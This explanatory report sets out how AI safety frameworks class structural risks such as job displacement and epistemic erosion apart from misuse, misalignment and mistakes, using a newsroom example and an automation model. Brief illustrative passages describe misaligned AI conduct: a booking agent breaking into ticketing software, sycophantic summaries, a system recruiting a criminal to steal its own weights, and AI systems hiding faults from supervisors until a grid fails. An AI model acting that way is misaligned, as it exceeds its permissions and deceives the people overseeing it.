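# Structural risks in AI safety frameworks: why economic displacement and epistemic erosion are classed apart from misalignment

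## What do AI safety frameworks mean by a structural risk?

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a structural risk is one that arises from incentives and interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and that none of them could remove alone. The two standard examples are the loss of paid work to AI and the decay of a society's shared knowledge. Many lists of AI risks separate these from people using AI to do harm and AI systems behaving in ways their developers never wanted, which receive most of the technical research.

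A list of AI risks is usually based on a risk taxonomy, a scheme that sorts possible harms into classes by a stated rule. The rule can sort harms by their cause, the intent behind them or the area of life they affect, and the same event may fall into different classes depending on the rule. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, worked with headings that include malicious use, overreliance on AI and loss of human agency.

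A safety framework is a document in which a developer, a government or an expert body sets out which AI risks it tracks and what it does about them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Companies tend to use the term only for their own plans, but in the wider sense it also covers expert assessments such as that report, which more than 100 independent experts wrote. A framework nearly always contains a taxonomy, even if only an implied one, because a developer has to decide what to test for before it can test.

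### The four kinds of risk

A widely useful version comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, but they intend the four groups to fit harms from AI in general.)

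Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, against the developer's intent. For example, a fraudster misuses a voice generator by copying a stranger's voice and phoning that person's grandmother to ask for money. The caller intends the harm, and the software may be working perfectly.

Misalignment occurs when something in an AI system or its training leads the system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an AI system to book cinema tickets. The system breaks into the ticketing software and takes seats that other people have already bought. It completes the task, but in a way the user would probably never have considered.

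A mistake is harm from an AI system that lacked the information to foresee it. Suppose an assistant tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral. Shah and colleagues use this case to distinguish mistakes from misalignment. The joke was harmful because of the user's surroundings, and inspecting the system would not have revealed the problem. They also count as a mistake an AI system's advice to put glue on pizza so that the cheese sticks, which came from taking a sarcastic tip seriously. That case fits the definition less well, because the text contained a clue that a more capable system might have caught.

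A structural risk can cause harm even when nobody acts maliciously and no program malfunctions, as job applications show. One applicant who polishes her letter with a language model (a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to produce more of it) gains a small advantage. Once every applicant does the same, employers can no longer learn much from the letters about who wrote them, and they receive far more of them. Employers then buy software to screen the applications, and applicants start tailoring their letters to the software. Most people end up worse off than before, but an applicant who goes back to writing without a model only puts herself at a disadvantage.

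The use of "structural" for cases like this comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). Shah and colleagues warn that their four groups overlap and do not cover every case, and that many real cases will be mixtures. The groups work best as questions to ask about an event, and more than one group can apply to the same event.

### Economic displacement and epistemic erosion

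Economic displacement is the loss of jobs, wages or bargaining power because AI does work that employers used to pay people for. It also affects people who keep their work, such as a translator who loses no clients but has to halve her rates because they can now threaten to use software instead.

Economic displacement counts as a structural risk regardless of how much has happened so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in certain exposed occupations, such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could substantially reduce employment and wages.

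Epistemic erosion is the gradual decline of a society's ability to form accurate beliefs, check claims and reason together. It differs from disinformation, though the two are easily confused. A good fact-checker can expose a piece of disinformation, such as a forged video, but epistemic erosion leaves fewer people with the time, skill and public trust to do that checking.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, describe several ways AI could cause epistemic erosion. The simplest is that AI can produce plausible text and images orders of magnitude faster than people can reliably verify them, so the unverified share grows even if nobody intends to deceive. Another is that people stop checking when it seems futile. The International AI Safety Report cites early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking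 and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

### One newsroom, four harms

Grey and Segerie expect news organisations under budget pressure to turn to AI-generated content. For example, a regional newspaper with twenty reporters might be losing money every year. Its editor could dismiss nearly all of them and have a language model write the paper from council documents, police statements and press releases, with a handful of staff to run it.

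A member of that staff has a friend standing in the local election. He pretends to need material for a training exercise, gets the model to write a report that the rival candidate has withdrawn, and publishes it the evening before the vote. This is misuse, because the developer forbids it and he knows the story is false. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) records a similar case from before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, in which a deepfake video (a realistic forgery made with AI) falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn.

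Misalignment could distort the response to an honest request. The editor thinks the mayor's housing plan is a waste of money. She mentions this in her instructions, then asks for a neutral summary of the plan. The summary that reaches readers is hostile, though neither she nor the developer wanted a slanted one. Researchers call a model's tendency to echo the user's opinion sycophancy. In one experiment that Shah and colleagues describe, users asked a model to comment on an argument and told it whether they liked the argument. The model's verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time. A likely reason is that human raters may have given better marks during training to answers that agreed with them.

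Suppose a council document lists Monday as the day a bridge will close for repairs. At a meeting, an official mentions that the work has moved to Friday, but nobody amends the document. A reporter in the room would have heard her. The model has only the document, so the newspaper prints Monday, and on Friday an ambulance driver who read it finds the bridge closed. This kind of failure is classed as a mistake. Shah and colleagues describe the same weakness in medicine, where staff often pass on key information by word of mouth and an AI system with access only to the digital records can miss it.

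The structural harm can occur even if the staff are honest, the summaries fair and the documents up to date. The newspaper's costs fall, so it can charge less for advertising, and papers in neighbouring towns start to lose customers to it. Their editors would prefer to keep their reporters, but within a few years most have made the same switch, because a paper that pays for twenty reporters cannot match the prices of one that pays for three. The result is economic displacement, in which reporters who lose their jobs find no other paper to move to and those still in work accept lower pay. The region also suffers epistemic erosion. Reporters no longer attend council meetings, and all the papers draw on the same press releases and on one another's copy, so a reader who checks a story in one paper against another is consulting the same source twice. Even if each article is faithful to its source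 material, people in the region have lost much of their means of finding out whether that material was true.

Whether the harm can be traced to one person's decision depends on how it is described. The editor of the first newspaper could have decided not to dismiss her staff, but the collapse of reporting as a trade across the region cannot be traced to her in the same way, because a rival would probably have switched first if she had kept them. A better model would not have helped either and, if anything, a cheaper and more accurate one would have persuaded the remaining editors to switch sooner.

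The newsroom example also fits the warning about mixtures. The cost pressure that led the paper to switch probably also led it to lose its sub-editor, who would have rung the council to confirm the date of the bridge works. So the mistake has a structural cause, even though its immediate cause is a missing piece of information.

### Structural, systemic, societal

Writers have not settled on one name for this class of risk. The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks", and places labour market effects in the last group. It uses "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Grey and Segerie also use "systemic", and they include both mass unemployment and epistemic erosion in the class. Other writers prefer "societal", which describes where the harm falls but not how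 it came about.

European law is the main source of confusion. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the large-scale harm that the most far-reaching general-purpose models could do, including harm from a single model. A lawyer reading the Act and an economist reading the International AI Safety Report may therefore mean different things by the term.

The term "structural" is imperfect. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, has a class called "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" for effects that build up slowly in areas such as employment and education. It puts damage to public trust from synthetic content in a separate class, "Information Integrity Risks", so its structural class covers only part of epistemic erosion. This report still uses "structural" because the word points to the cause and has no competing meaning in the AI Act.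 The report keeps "systemic" and "societal" for sources that use them.

Dragan and colleagues write "accidents" where the longer paper has "mistakes", and older texts use "accident" more broadly. In the common split of AI risks into misuse and accidents, misalignment counts as an accident, so an "accident" in a text from before about 2020 may be what DeepMind's researchers would now call misalignment. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) criticises that split because it leaves no proper place for structural risks, such as widespread labour displacement by AI.

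### The puzzle

In the structural version of the newsroom story, every AI system did what its user asked. Grey and Segerie say the same of their "systemic" class in general, where the harm can come from many systems that are each "working exactly as designed". This is awkward for a field that has put much of its effort into getting AI systems to do what people intend, because a developer could succeed completely at that and the reporters would still be out of work.

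It would be odd for a list of AI risks to omit these harms, because the model's low cost and high quality drove the whole sequence. One objection is that the risks are not specific to AI, since newspapers cut staff before language models existed and societies have laws on employment, competition and the press to deal with the results.

It is also unclear who should act. The editor cannot fix the regional market alone. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from their technical plan because they consider them much harder for a developer to address and often in need of new norms or institutions. They still think better alignment techniques would help governments carry out whatever remedies they choose. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of AI risks in India's digital public services, excludes economy-wide job loss and the disappearance of shared "epistemic baselines" because its compilers wanted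 evidence from systems already in use and judged that such evidence did not yet cover these harms. Neither reason for excluding a harm settles what kind of risk it is or who should prevent it.

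## Is structural risk a separate kind of risk, or a way of looking at every risk?

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about structural risk in February 2019, most people who discussed the dangers of AI sorted them into misuse and accidents, with misalignment counted as a kind of accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), for example, counts it as an accident when a machine learning system does harm because its designers gave it the wrong objective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the two categories were useful but objected that both direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that failed.

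An analyst who looks only at the last step in the causal chain leading to a harm will look for remedies there, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culpable users. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the chain was often much longer and offered more places to intervene. They gave the example of the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive powers into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But in that account the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, so an analyst who considered only accidents and misuse would have no reason to look at the railways.

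Zwetsloot and Dafoe called their alternative a structural perspective. Social scientists use "structure" for the environment and incentives in which people act, and "agency" for what a particular person chooses to do. An analyst concerned with misuse would want to change a malicious person's motives or take away their access, and one concerned with accidents would want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. In both cases, one person could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same whatever any one person did. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

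### AI's effect on structure, and structure's effect on AI

Taking the structural perspective means asking how AI changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation changes what people do with AI.

The main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state deters attack because it could still strike back after an enemy's first strike, using missiles and submarines that the enemy cannot find. Better AI analysis of sensor data might let a rival find and destroy them. A government that fears this has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system were involved in the war itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put labour displacement in the same group because AI could make it increasingly attractive for firms to replace workers with capital. Economic displacement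 was therefore one of the examples from the start, but epistemic erosion was not, and deepfakes appear in the article only as a case of misuse.

A fatal crash in 2018 illustrates how structure affects AI. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made this a textbook accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that, if it was oversensitive, the car would look worse than competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained.

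Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can reduce that kind of pressure. No authority can do the same between countries, which is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry about weapons. They cite Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. Military planners could fully understand the accident risk and still accept it.

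Asking how AI affects structure can reveal harms that a list of misuse and accidents would miss, such as a nuclear war in which no AI system takes part. Asking how structure affects AI mostly reveals deeper causes of harms already on the list, such as the Uber crash, which was still an accident. Later writers have probably found it so hard to agree on whether structural risk is a category because the nuclear example suggests that it is, while the Uber example suggests that it isn't.

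### How the perspective became a category

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted the structural perspective to complement the other two. They gave analysts questions to ask, such as whether a technology makes it harder to tell attackers from defenders or makes competition look more winner-take-all, but did not list structural risks. They weren't strict about the wording, though, and near the end of the article they referred to "structural risks" that leaders can recognise and address together.

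Dafoe had used the noun "structural risks" five weeks earlier. The conference schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019) lists his talk on 5 January, and his slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), include one headed "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence". Beside "accidents" and "misuse", the slide lists eight "structural sources of risk", among them high uncertainty, unclear responsibility and competitive incentives. All eight also appear near the start of the talk as properties that make AI hard to govern. The slide therefore lists causes of risk under a heading that names a class of risks.

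The idea of structural risk began as a way to widen the analysis, but later publications used the term for a kind of risk. Dafoe's essay *AI governance* (2020) has the heading "Misuse Risks, Accident Risks, Structural Risks", although he still called them lenses in the text. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as three things that organisations have to manage, with a footnote to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Pilditch's *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) has the subtitle "A Structural AI Risk", which treats structural risks as countable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, mentions structural risks mainly to explain that they are "not a design target" of its own list.

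The change from "a structural perspective" to "structural risks" is easy to understand. A list of risks needs entries, and a perspective doesn't fit beside "misuse risks" as a category of risk does.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), AI governance researchers Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue that structural risk is primarily a perspective, which involves asking how incentives make even competent and well-intentioned people more likely to do something harmful. This question applies to any risk, so they think it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, or how much money should go to structural risk as opposed to accidents. They suggest asking how important structural causes are for a given risk, and how much changing people's incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

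Clarke and Whittlestone do describe two groups of risk that the perspective brings out, which match the two directions in the 2019 article: AI risks with structural causes, and "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI. Both groups can include misuse and accidents. For example, researchers may publish a language model because their reputations depend on publishing, which is a structural cause, and propagandists may then misuse the model to produce misinformation. In a footnote, they allow that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important. They ask anyone who does so to define it clearly, and they warn that its boundaries would be vague.

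### Krueger's attack on "accident" and "misuse"

The best-known criticism of the older division between accident and misuse is David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). Krueger, an AI safety researcher, was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly because much of the harm would fall on other people. In his view, calling the result an accident absolves developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did, while calling it misuse wrongly suggests that they meant to do harm. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he argued, but most people are "somewhat selfish" and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

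Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents. If a driver shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and crashes into a shop, it is natural to say he did so accidentally, but nobody thinks him innocent. Rohin Shah went further, arguing that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggested to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point. Two years later, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind described structural risks as harms for which "no single agent is at fault".

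The argument about connotations makes it easy to miss that Krueger's complaint differs from the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe made in 2019. They objected that the words "accident" and "misuse" leave out part of the causal chain. Much of what Krueger describes is fault, which already has its own terms. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post sets out a legal scale that runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents that nobody could have expected. A developer who knows that a system may be dangerous and releases it for the money is reckless, and that recklessness can be attributed to a particular person or company. Krueger is right that some risks are neither accidents nor misuse, but only some of those risks are structural.

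Byrnes gave a better case for a separate class while defending the word "accident". In his example, two countries at war each use advanced AI, the systems do what the generals want, and the fighting kills everyone. Nothing malfunctions, and Byrnes saw no need to call either side a bad actor. Because of such cases, he agreed with Krueger that some risks are neither accidents nor misuse.

Krueger also claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. Directly below that, he recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer, although they had written there that such a proportion makes no sense if structure is a perspective. His claim requires structural risk to be a distinct category. Otherwise, the most he can say is that incentives play an important part in most of the scenarios that worry him, which is plausible but much weaker.

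### Kilian's three classes

Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute has made the most detailed attempt to set boundaries for structural risk. His *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised 2025) keeps Clarke's two groups under new names and adds feedback loops as a third.

An antecedent structural cause is a social condition that precedes the AI hazard. For example, a company might release a model before testing it properly because a competitor is about to release one. Kilian's longer example is programmers' norm of sharing their work openly. If a developer publishes a powerful model in full, hostile states and criminals get it along with everyone else and can remove its safeguards with a little extra training.

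With an antecedent AI system cause, the technology comes first and changes the setting. Kilian's main example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. He thinks it gradually shifts users' preferences towards more extreme content because this makes their behaviour easier to predict, and that political polarisation follows.

Kilian describes harmful ("deleterious") feedback loops, in which each change strengthens the next. For example, companies cut corners on safety to stay ahead, governments invest more because they fear falling behind, and the public money speeds up the companies. Kilian describes a similar loop between the United States and China. China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the military increased American distrust, so the United States restricted sales of advanced chips. The restrictions then encouraged a black market and sped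 up China's efforts to make its own chips.

These classes are useful for tracing causes, but they don't determine what counts as a structural risk. Kilian calls the classification "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". The antecedent of the chip dispute depends on whether the account begins with Chinese policy, American distrust or the military value of AI. He also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so his third class differs from the others only in how much the loops matter. His short example of an antecedent AI system cause is the use of AI to design a biological weapon, which practically every list would put under misuse. The classification can't exclude that case, because AI changes the situation by making such weapons easier to design.

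Kilian seems to accept this. He says that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective", and that they could be grouped with accidents and misuse in a broader category. His proposal for measurement is consistent with this view. His index would combine the spread of AI, its integration into business and defence, the state of AI policy, and people's dependence on the technology, each scored on a common scale such as 1 to 10. He says explicitly that the scores would measure structural forces and no specific risk. A government could use such an index to see whether pressure was rising in general, but not to decide whether a particular harm was structural.

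### If every risk has structural causes

The most serious objection to treating structural risk as a separate class is that if every risk has structural causes, the label "structural" applies to all of them and can't be used to sort them.

There is good evidence for the premise. Researchers who study industrial disasters have long looked for causes beyond the broken part or the careless operator. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies their work to AI and argues that risk depends on the structure of the whole system, so the best protection is often a design in which the hazard never arises. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process they have set themselves. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986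 Challenger disaster, in which a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Yet Grey and Segerie use Challenger as their first example of an accident. Both descriptions fit, because the seal did fail and NASA had grown used to flying with the problem.

Misuse can also be structural. In the discussion of Krueger's post, the commenter zeshen compared three kinds of death by shooting: an actor mistakes a real gun for a prop, a pupil attacks a school, and soldiers fight a war. These look like an accident, a misuse and a structural harm respectively, but zeshen added that all three are structural in different ways, and that blaming whatever comes just before the death can be misleading.

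The objection succeeds if every risk with a structural cause counts as structural. The best reply is to count only risks in which structural causes dominate, along the lines of Clarke and Whittlestone's footnote. In Grey and Segerie's other accident, the Mariner 1 spacecraft was lost on its way to Venus because of a missing hyphen in its guidance code. Deadlines and budgets might well help explain why nobody caught the error, but one person could have saved the spacecraft by typing one character. No one person has a similarly simple fix when an entire industry replaces its workers, as the regional newspapers did. Both events have structural causes, but those causes dominate only in the newspapers' case.

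One way to make "dominate" more exact is to compare what different changes would achieve. Suppose ten companies test self-driving cars, and each has a 2% chance of a fatal crash in a year with its emergency brake off and a 0.5% chance with it on. With every brake off, the expected number of fatal crashes is 0.2 a year. If one company switches its brake on, the number falls to 0.185, a reduction of 7.5%. If a rule makes all ten companies switch their brakes on, it falls to 0.05, a reduction of 75%. By this measure the industry has a structural problem, because the rule reduces the risk far more than one company can by acting alone.

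The comparison needs a second condition, however, because it would otherwise count some misuse as structural. Telephone fraud is a standard case of misuse, yet thousands of people commit it, and the total would hardly fall if one of them stopped. The car companies differ because, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe note in passing, structural pressure also affects well-intentioned and competent people. A careful company loses ground to its rivals if it keeps the brake enabled, but an honest person faces no such pressure to commit fraud.

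Even with both conditions, the answer still changes with the level of description, as it did with the newspapers. One company's brake cuts the danger beside its own test route by three-quarters but barely changes the total for the industry. A legislature that can pass the rule is also arguably a single agent that could remove the risk, so the class only makes sense if "no single agent" means none of the people and companies caught up in the competition.

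Clarke later considered calling a harm an accident if it came mostly from incompetence, misuse if mostly from malice, and structural if mostly from incentives, but concluded that it was "pretty unclear" what "mostly" would mean. In the Uber crash, for example, the pedestrian would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake on, and might also have lived if nobody had pressured them to impress. When a harm needs two causes at once, removing either prevents it, and there is no obvious way to divide the responsibility between them.

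Structural risk is still a meaningful class. Most useful categories have unclear edges, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that its own three are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The unclear edges do limit what people can do with the class. They can reasonably include economy-wide job losses and exclude a missing hyphen, but they can't add up the members of the class and conclude that structural risk makes up most of the danger from AI.

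A framework can also describe risks along several dimensions instead of sorting them into categories. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses seven, including intent, whether one agent or several are involved, and whether the path to harm is linear. It classes a sudden loss of control over an AI system, for instance, as single-agent and linear. Under such a scheme, the Uber crash could have one entry for the failed safeguard and another for the competition behind it, and nobody would have to decide which was the real cause. The drawbacks are that the table has seven columns where most frameworks have three or four headings, and that a developer would still have to decide which entries to work on.

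## Why do frameworks separate these harms from misalignment?

Grouping risks by what would reduce them helps a developer choose what to work on. Shah and colleagues defined their four areas this way, focusing more on what drives a harm, such as whether a person or an AI system has bad intentions, than on the field in which the harm occurs. For example, a cyberattack on a hospital is misuse if a criminal directs the AI system, and misalignment if the system attacks against the wishes of its developer and user. The damage to the hospital is the same in both cases, but a developer would respond to misuse by restricting access and watching for suspicious requests, and to misalignment by changing the system's training and limiting what it can do unsupervised.

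Both responses assume an adversary, and structural risks have their own area because they may not involve one. Shah and colleagues trace them to factors such as incentives and culture. Google DeepMind would find no dangerous requests to block in the accounts of the newspaper editors who replaced their reporters, and no hidden goal to remove from the model. Grey and Segerie also sort risks to find places to intervene, but they sort by who or what bears primary responsibility. For the risks they class as "systemic", responsibility spreads across so many people and systems that they think ordinary ways of holding someone accountable no longer work.

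In episode 45 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Samuel Albanie, one of the DeepMind paper's authors, said that the areas, which overlap, were mainly useful for organising countermeasures. The paper gives the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it steal its weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Its authors would use defences against both misuse and misalignment in that case.

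That overlap does little harm, because DeepMind works on both areas. The boundary of structural risk matters more, because DeepMind leaves structural risks out of its technical plan and defines them in two ways. In the paper's summary, they are harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that "simply" changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. In the chapter on risk areas, they are harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that last long enough for people to counteract them in principle. DeepMind adds that these risks often need new norms or institutions, that people may disagree politically about what would count as a solution, and that nobody can assess them by examining a model alone.

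### The counterfactual test

The definition in the summary is a counterfactual test. A harm counts as structural if no single change of the kinds listed would have prevented it. In the newsroom story, the collapse of reporting across the region is structural, but the false election report and the slanted summary are not, because one such change would have prevented each.

The word "one" is harder to apply in less tidy cases. Shah and colleagues point out that if only one developer adopts safeguards against misuse, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. No single system's safety controls would then prevent the attack, but the test still excludes this case because the attack would not have happened if the attacker had behaved differently.

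Misalignment is harder to exclude. Suppose five power companies use AI systems from five developers, and every system has learned to hide small faults from its supervisors. The faults add up until the grid fails. Any four of the systems would have been enough to cause this, so correcting just one would not have prevented the blackout, and it passes the test. Yet the blackout is plainly a case of misalignment, and the obvious remedy is to retrain the systems.

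A better, stricter test is whether the harm would still have occurred if every AI system involved had been aligned. The blackout isn't structural by this test, because the grid would have stayed up. The job losses at the regional newspapers are structural, because the papers would still have dismissed their reporters.

### Ten firms that automate

The numbers in the following example are invented. Ten firms of equal size sell to the public, and many of their customers work for one of the ten. Each firm can save £3 million a year by replacing its workers with an aligned AI system. The dismissed workers have less to spend, so the industry loses £5 million a year in sales for every firm that automates. The ten firms share that loss equally, at £0.5 million each. The example assumes that nothing replaces the lost spending.

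| Firms that automate | Change in profit for each firm that automates | Change in profit for each firm that does not | Total lost spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.5 | −0.5 | 5 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −2.5 | 25 |
| 9 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 45 |
| 10 | −2 | – | 50 |

The first firm to automate saves 3 and loses 0.5 in sales, so it gains 2.5. Whatever the other firms do, a firm is 2.5 better off if it automates. But once all ten have automated, each has saved 3 and lost 5 in sales, so each is 2 worse off than at the start. If one firm then rehires its staff, total lost spending falls only from 50 to 45, and that firm's loss grows from 2 to 4.5. The AI systems do what the firms ask throughout, so better alignment would not help. The harm passes both the counterfactual test and the stricter one about every system.

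Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) generalize this in *The AI Layoff Trap*. If a firm saves *s* by automating a task, the industry loses ℓ in spending, and *N* firms share the loss, the firm gains *s* − ℓ/*N*. In the example, that is 3 − 5/10 = 2.5. A firm profits from automating whenever *N* is greater than ℓ/*s*, which here is about 1.7, so even two competing firms would both automate and end up worse off. A monopolist would keep its staff because it would bear the whole loss of 5 to save 3.

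When the saving is smaller than the lost spending, as it is here, economists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, each firm does better by automating, yet all the firms would do better if none automated. This happens even though every firm in the model can foresee the consequences. Cheaper AI can make the problem worse, since a larger saving gives each firm a stronger reason to automate. In the example, the firms as a group gain only if the saving rises above 5, and even then the dismissed workers have lost their wages.

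The result depends heavily on nothing replacing the lost spending. If new jobs or benefits replaced 40% of it, the loss per automating firm would fall from 5 to 3 and the firms would break even when all of them automated. If they replaced half, each firm would end up 0.5 better off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also analyse a fuller version, in which each further task is harder to automate than the last. In that version, firms automate more than is good for them as a group unless other income fully replaces the lost wages. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, because each firm receives only a share of the extra spending.

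Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that past technologies often led to better-paid work eventually, but they cite evidence that displaced workers suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. Their model does not establish how much income AI will replace, but it does show that firms could damage their own market with AI systems that work perfectly.

### One supplier instead of ten

Suppose each of the ten firms buys its AI system from a different developer. A developer that refused to let its customer replace workers would lose the sale to a rival, and the layoffs would still happen. The harm therefore passes the counterfactual test for developers as well as for firms.

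Suppose that one developer supplies all ten firms and nobody else sells a comparable system. The developer could stop all ten from automating by forbidding customers to replace whole workforces, or by raising its price by more than 2.5 per firm. Changing one organisation's behaviour would prevent the harm, so the harm no longer passes the test, even though the workers and firms are in the same position as before. The test's result therefore depends on how concentrated the AI market is.

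Even so, the developer might have little reason to prevent the harm. If it raised its price by just under 2.5, every firm would still buy. The developer would collect almost 25, and each firm would end up about 4.5 worse off than if none had automated.

It is also unclear which of DeepMind's areas the harm would then belong to. The firms use the system as its developer intends, so they aren't misusing it. The system does what the developer wants, so it isn't misaligned. Everyone can foresee the result, so it is hard to call it a mistake. The harm could still count as structural under the definition in the chapter on risk areas, provided the developer accepts the damage without aiming at it. It is awkward, even in a list that doesn't claim to be complete, if a merger between two AI companies can take a harm out of the structural area without changing anything for the people it affects.

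The same problem affects one of their own examples, which is that AI could lock in people's values if everyone relied on the same assistant for morally important decisions. The assistant's developer could presumably redesign it to present several moral views, and changing that one system might prevent the harm.

If the ten firms that buy AI merged, the new firm would no longer want to automate, because it would bear all the lost spending. A merger of the ten suppliers would leave the firms wanting to automate as much as before, but the merged supplier could stop them by refusing to sell. It could do so only while it was irreplaceable, and its refusal would give competitors a reason to enter the market. A single supplier therefore changes who could be responsible for preventing the harm more than it changes why the harm occurs.

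### Harm that nobody intends

The criterion that no human or AI intends the harm mainly excludes misuse. Suppose someone planning a cyberattack divides the work into five harmless-looking requests and sends each to a different developer's system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives examples of help an aligned system could permissibly give, such as interpreting logs or adapting existing code. Perhaps no developer acting alone could stop the attack. Albanie told Filan that DeepMind's approach does not explicitly handle harm that builds up piecemeal across many actors. But the attack is still misuse, because one person plans all of it and intends the result.

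The criterion works only if intending a harm differs from foreseeing it. The managers in the ten-firm example know that dismissed workers will suffer, and in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model they also know how much spending the industry will lose. If foresight counted as intent, well-informed managers would be guilty of something close to misuse, while ignorant managers who made the same decisions would be part of a structural problem. It seems more natural to say that both groups want lower costs and accept the damage.

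Shah and colleagues do not apply the criterion strictly. Their examples of structural risks include AI making deniable attacks easier and helping dictatorships stay in power, although people attack their enemies and hold on to power intentionally. The best defence of these examples is that nobody has to intend the wider change. A general who orders a deniable attack wants to damage one enemy, and may not want a world where every country can attack its neighbours anonymously. It is harder to explain why they list the possibility of AI systems becoming conscious. That would raise ethical problems even if one company owned the only such system, so it need not involve interactions among many people or systems.

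### Seconds or years

Structural risks must develop over a long time scale, which separates them from mistakes. In the paper, a mistake comes from a short series of outputs, during which the surroundings stay roughly constant. For example, an AI system that doesn't know a power line needs maintenance might overload it and cause a power cut. By contrast, the regional newspapers took years to replace their reporters, and the advertising market changed during that time.

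A flash crash, in which prices collapse within seconds or minutes, does not fit this division. In a simplified example, ten investment firms each use a trading program that sells a certain share if its price falls below 98. The share stands at 100 until one large but ordinary sale pushes it to 97. All ten programs sell within seconds, each sale lowers the price by another 2, and the share ends at 77.

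Each program did what its owner asked, and nobody wanted a crash. If any one program had been removed, the price would still have fallen to 79. The crash therefore passes the counterfactual test, but it happens far too quickly to meet the long time scale requirement. It doesn't fit well as a mistake either, since no program's sale would have done much damage by itself. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists both herding and a lack of system-level safety, and warns that safe components can be unsafe in combination.

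The requirement could still cover the crash if the cause was the spread of similar trading programs, which may have taken years. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's avalanche comparison supports this reading, because the slope becomes steep long before the snow moves. But many accidents also have slow causes, such as the competition behind the Uber crash, which had presumably built up over years. The requirement therefore excludes very little if slow background causes count. If they don't, it excludes the trading crash, which is a clear case of harm from interaction.

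Duration is more useful for choosing a response. Regulators could watch the newspapers switch over several years and intervene partway through, though governments might not use the time that a slow harm gives them. An exchange that wants to stop a flash crash needs an automatic trading halt in place before the crash begins. The speed of the harm doesn't explain why it happened in either case.

### What an examination of the model can reveal

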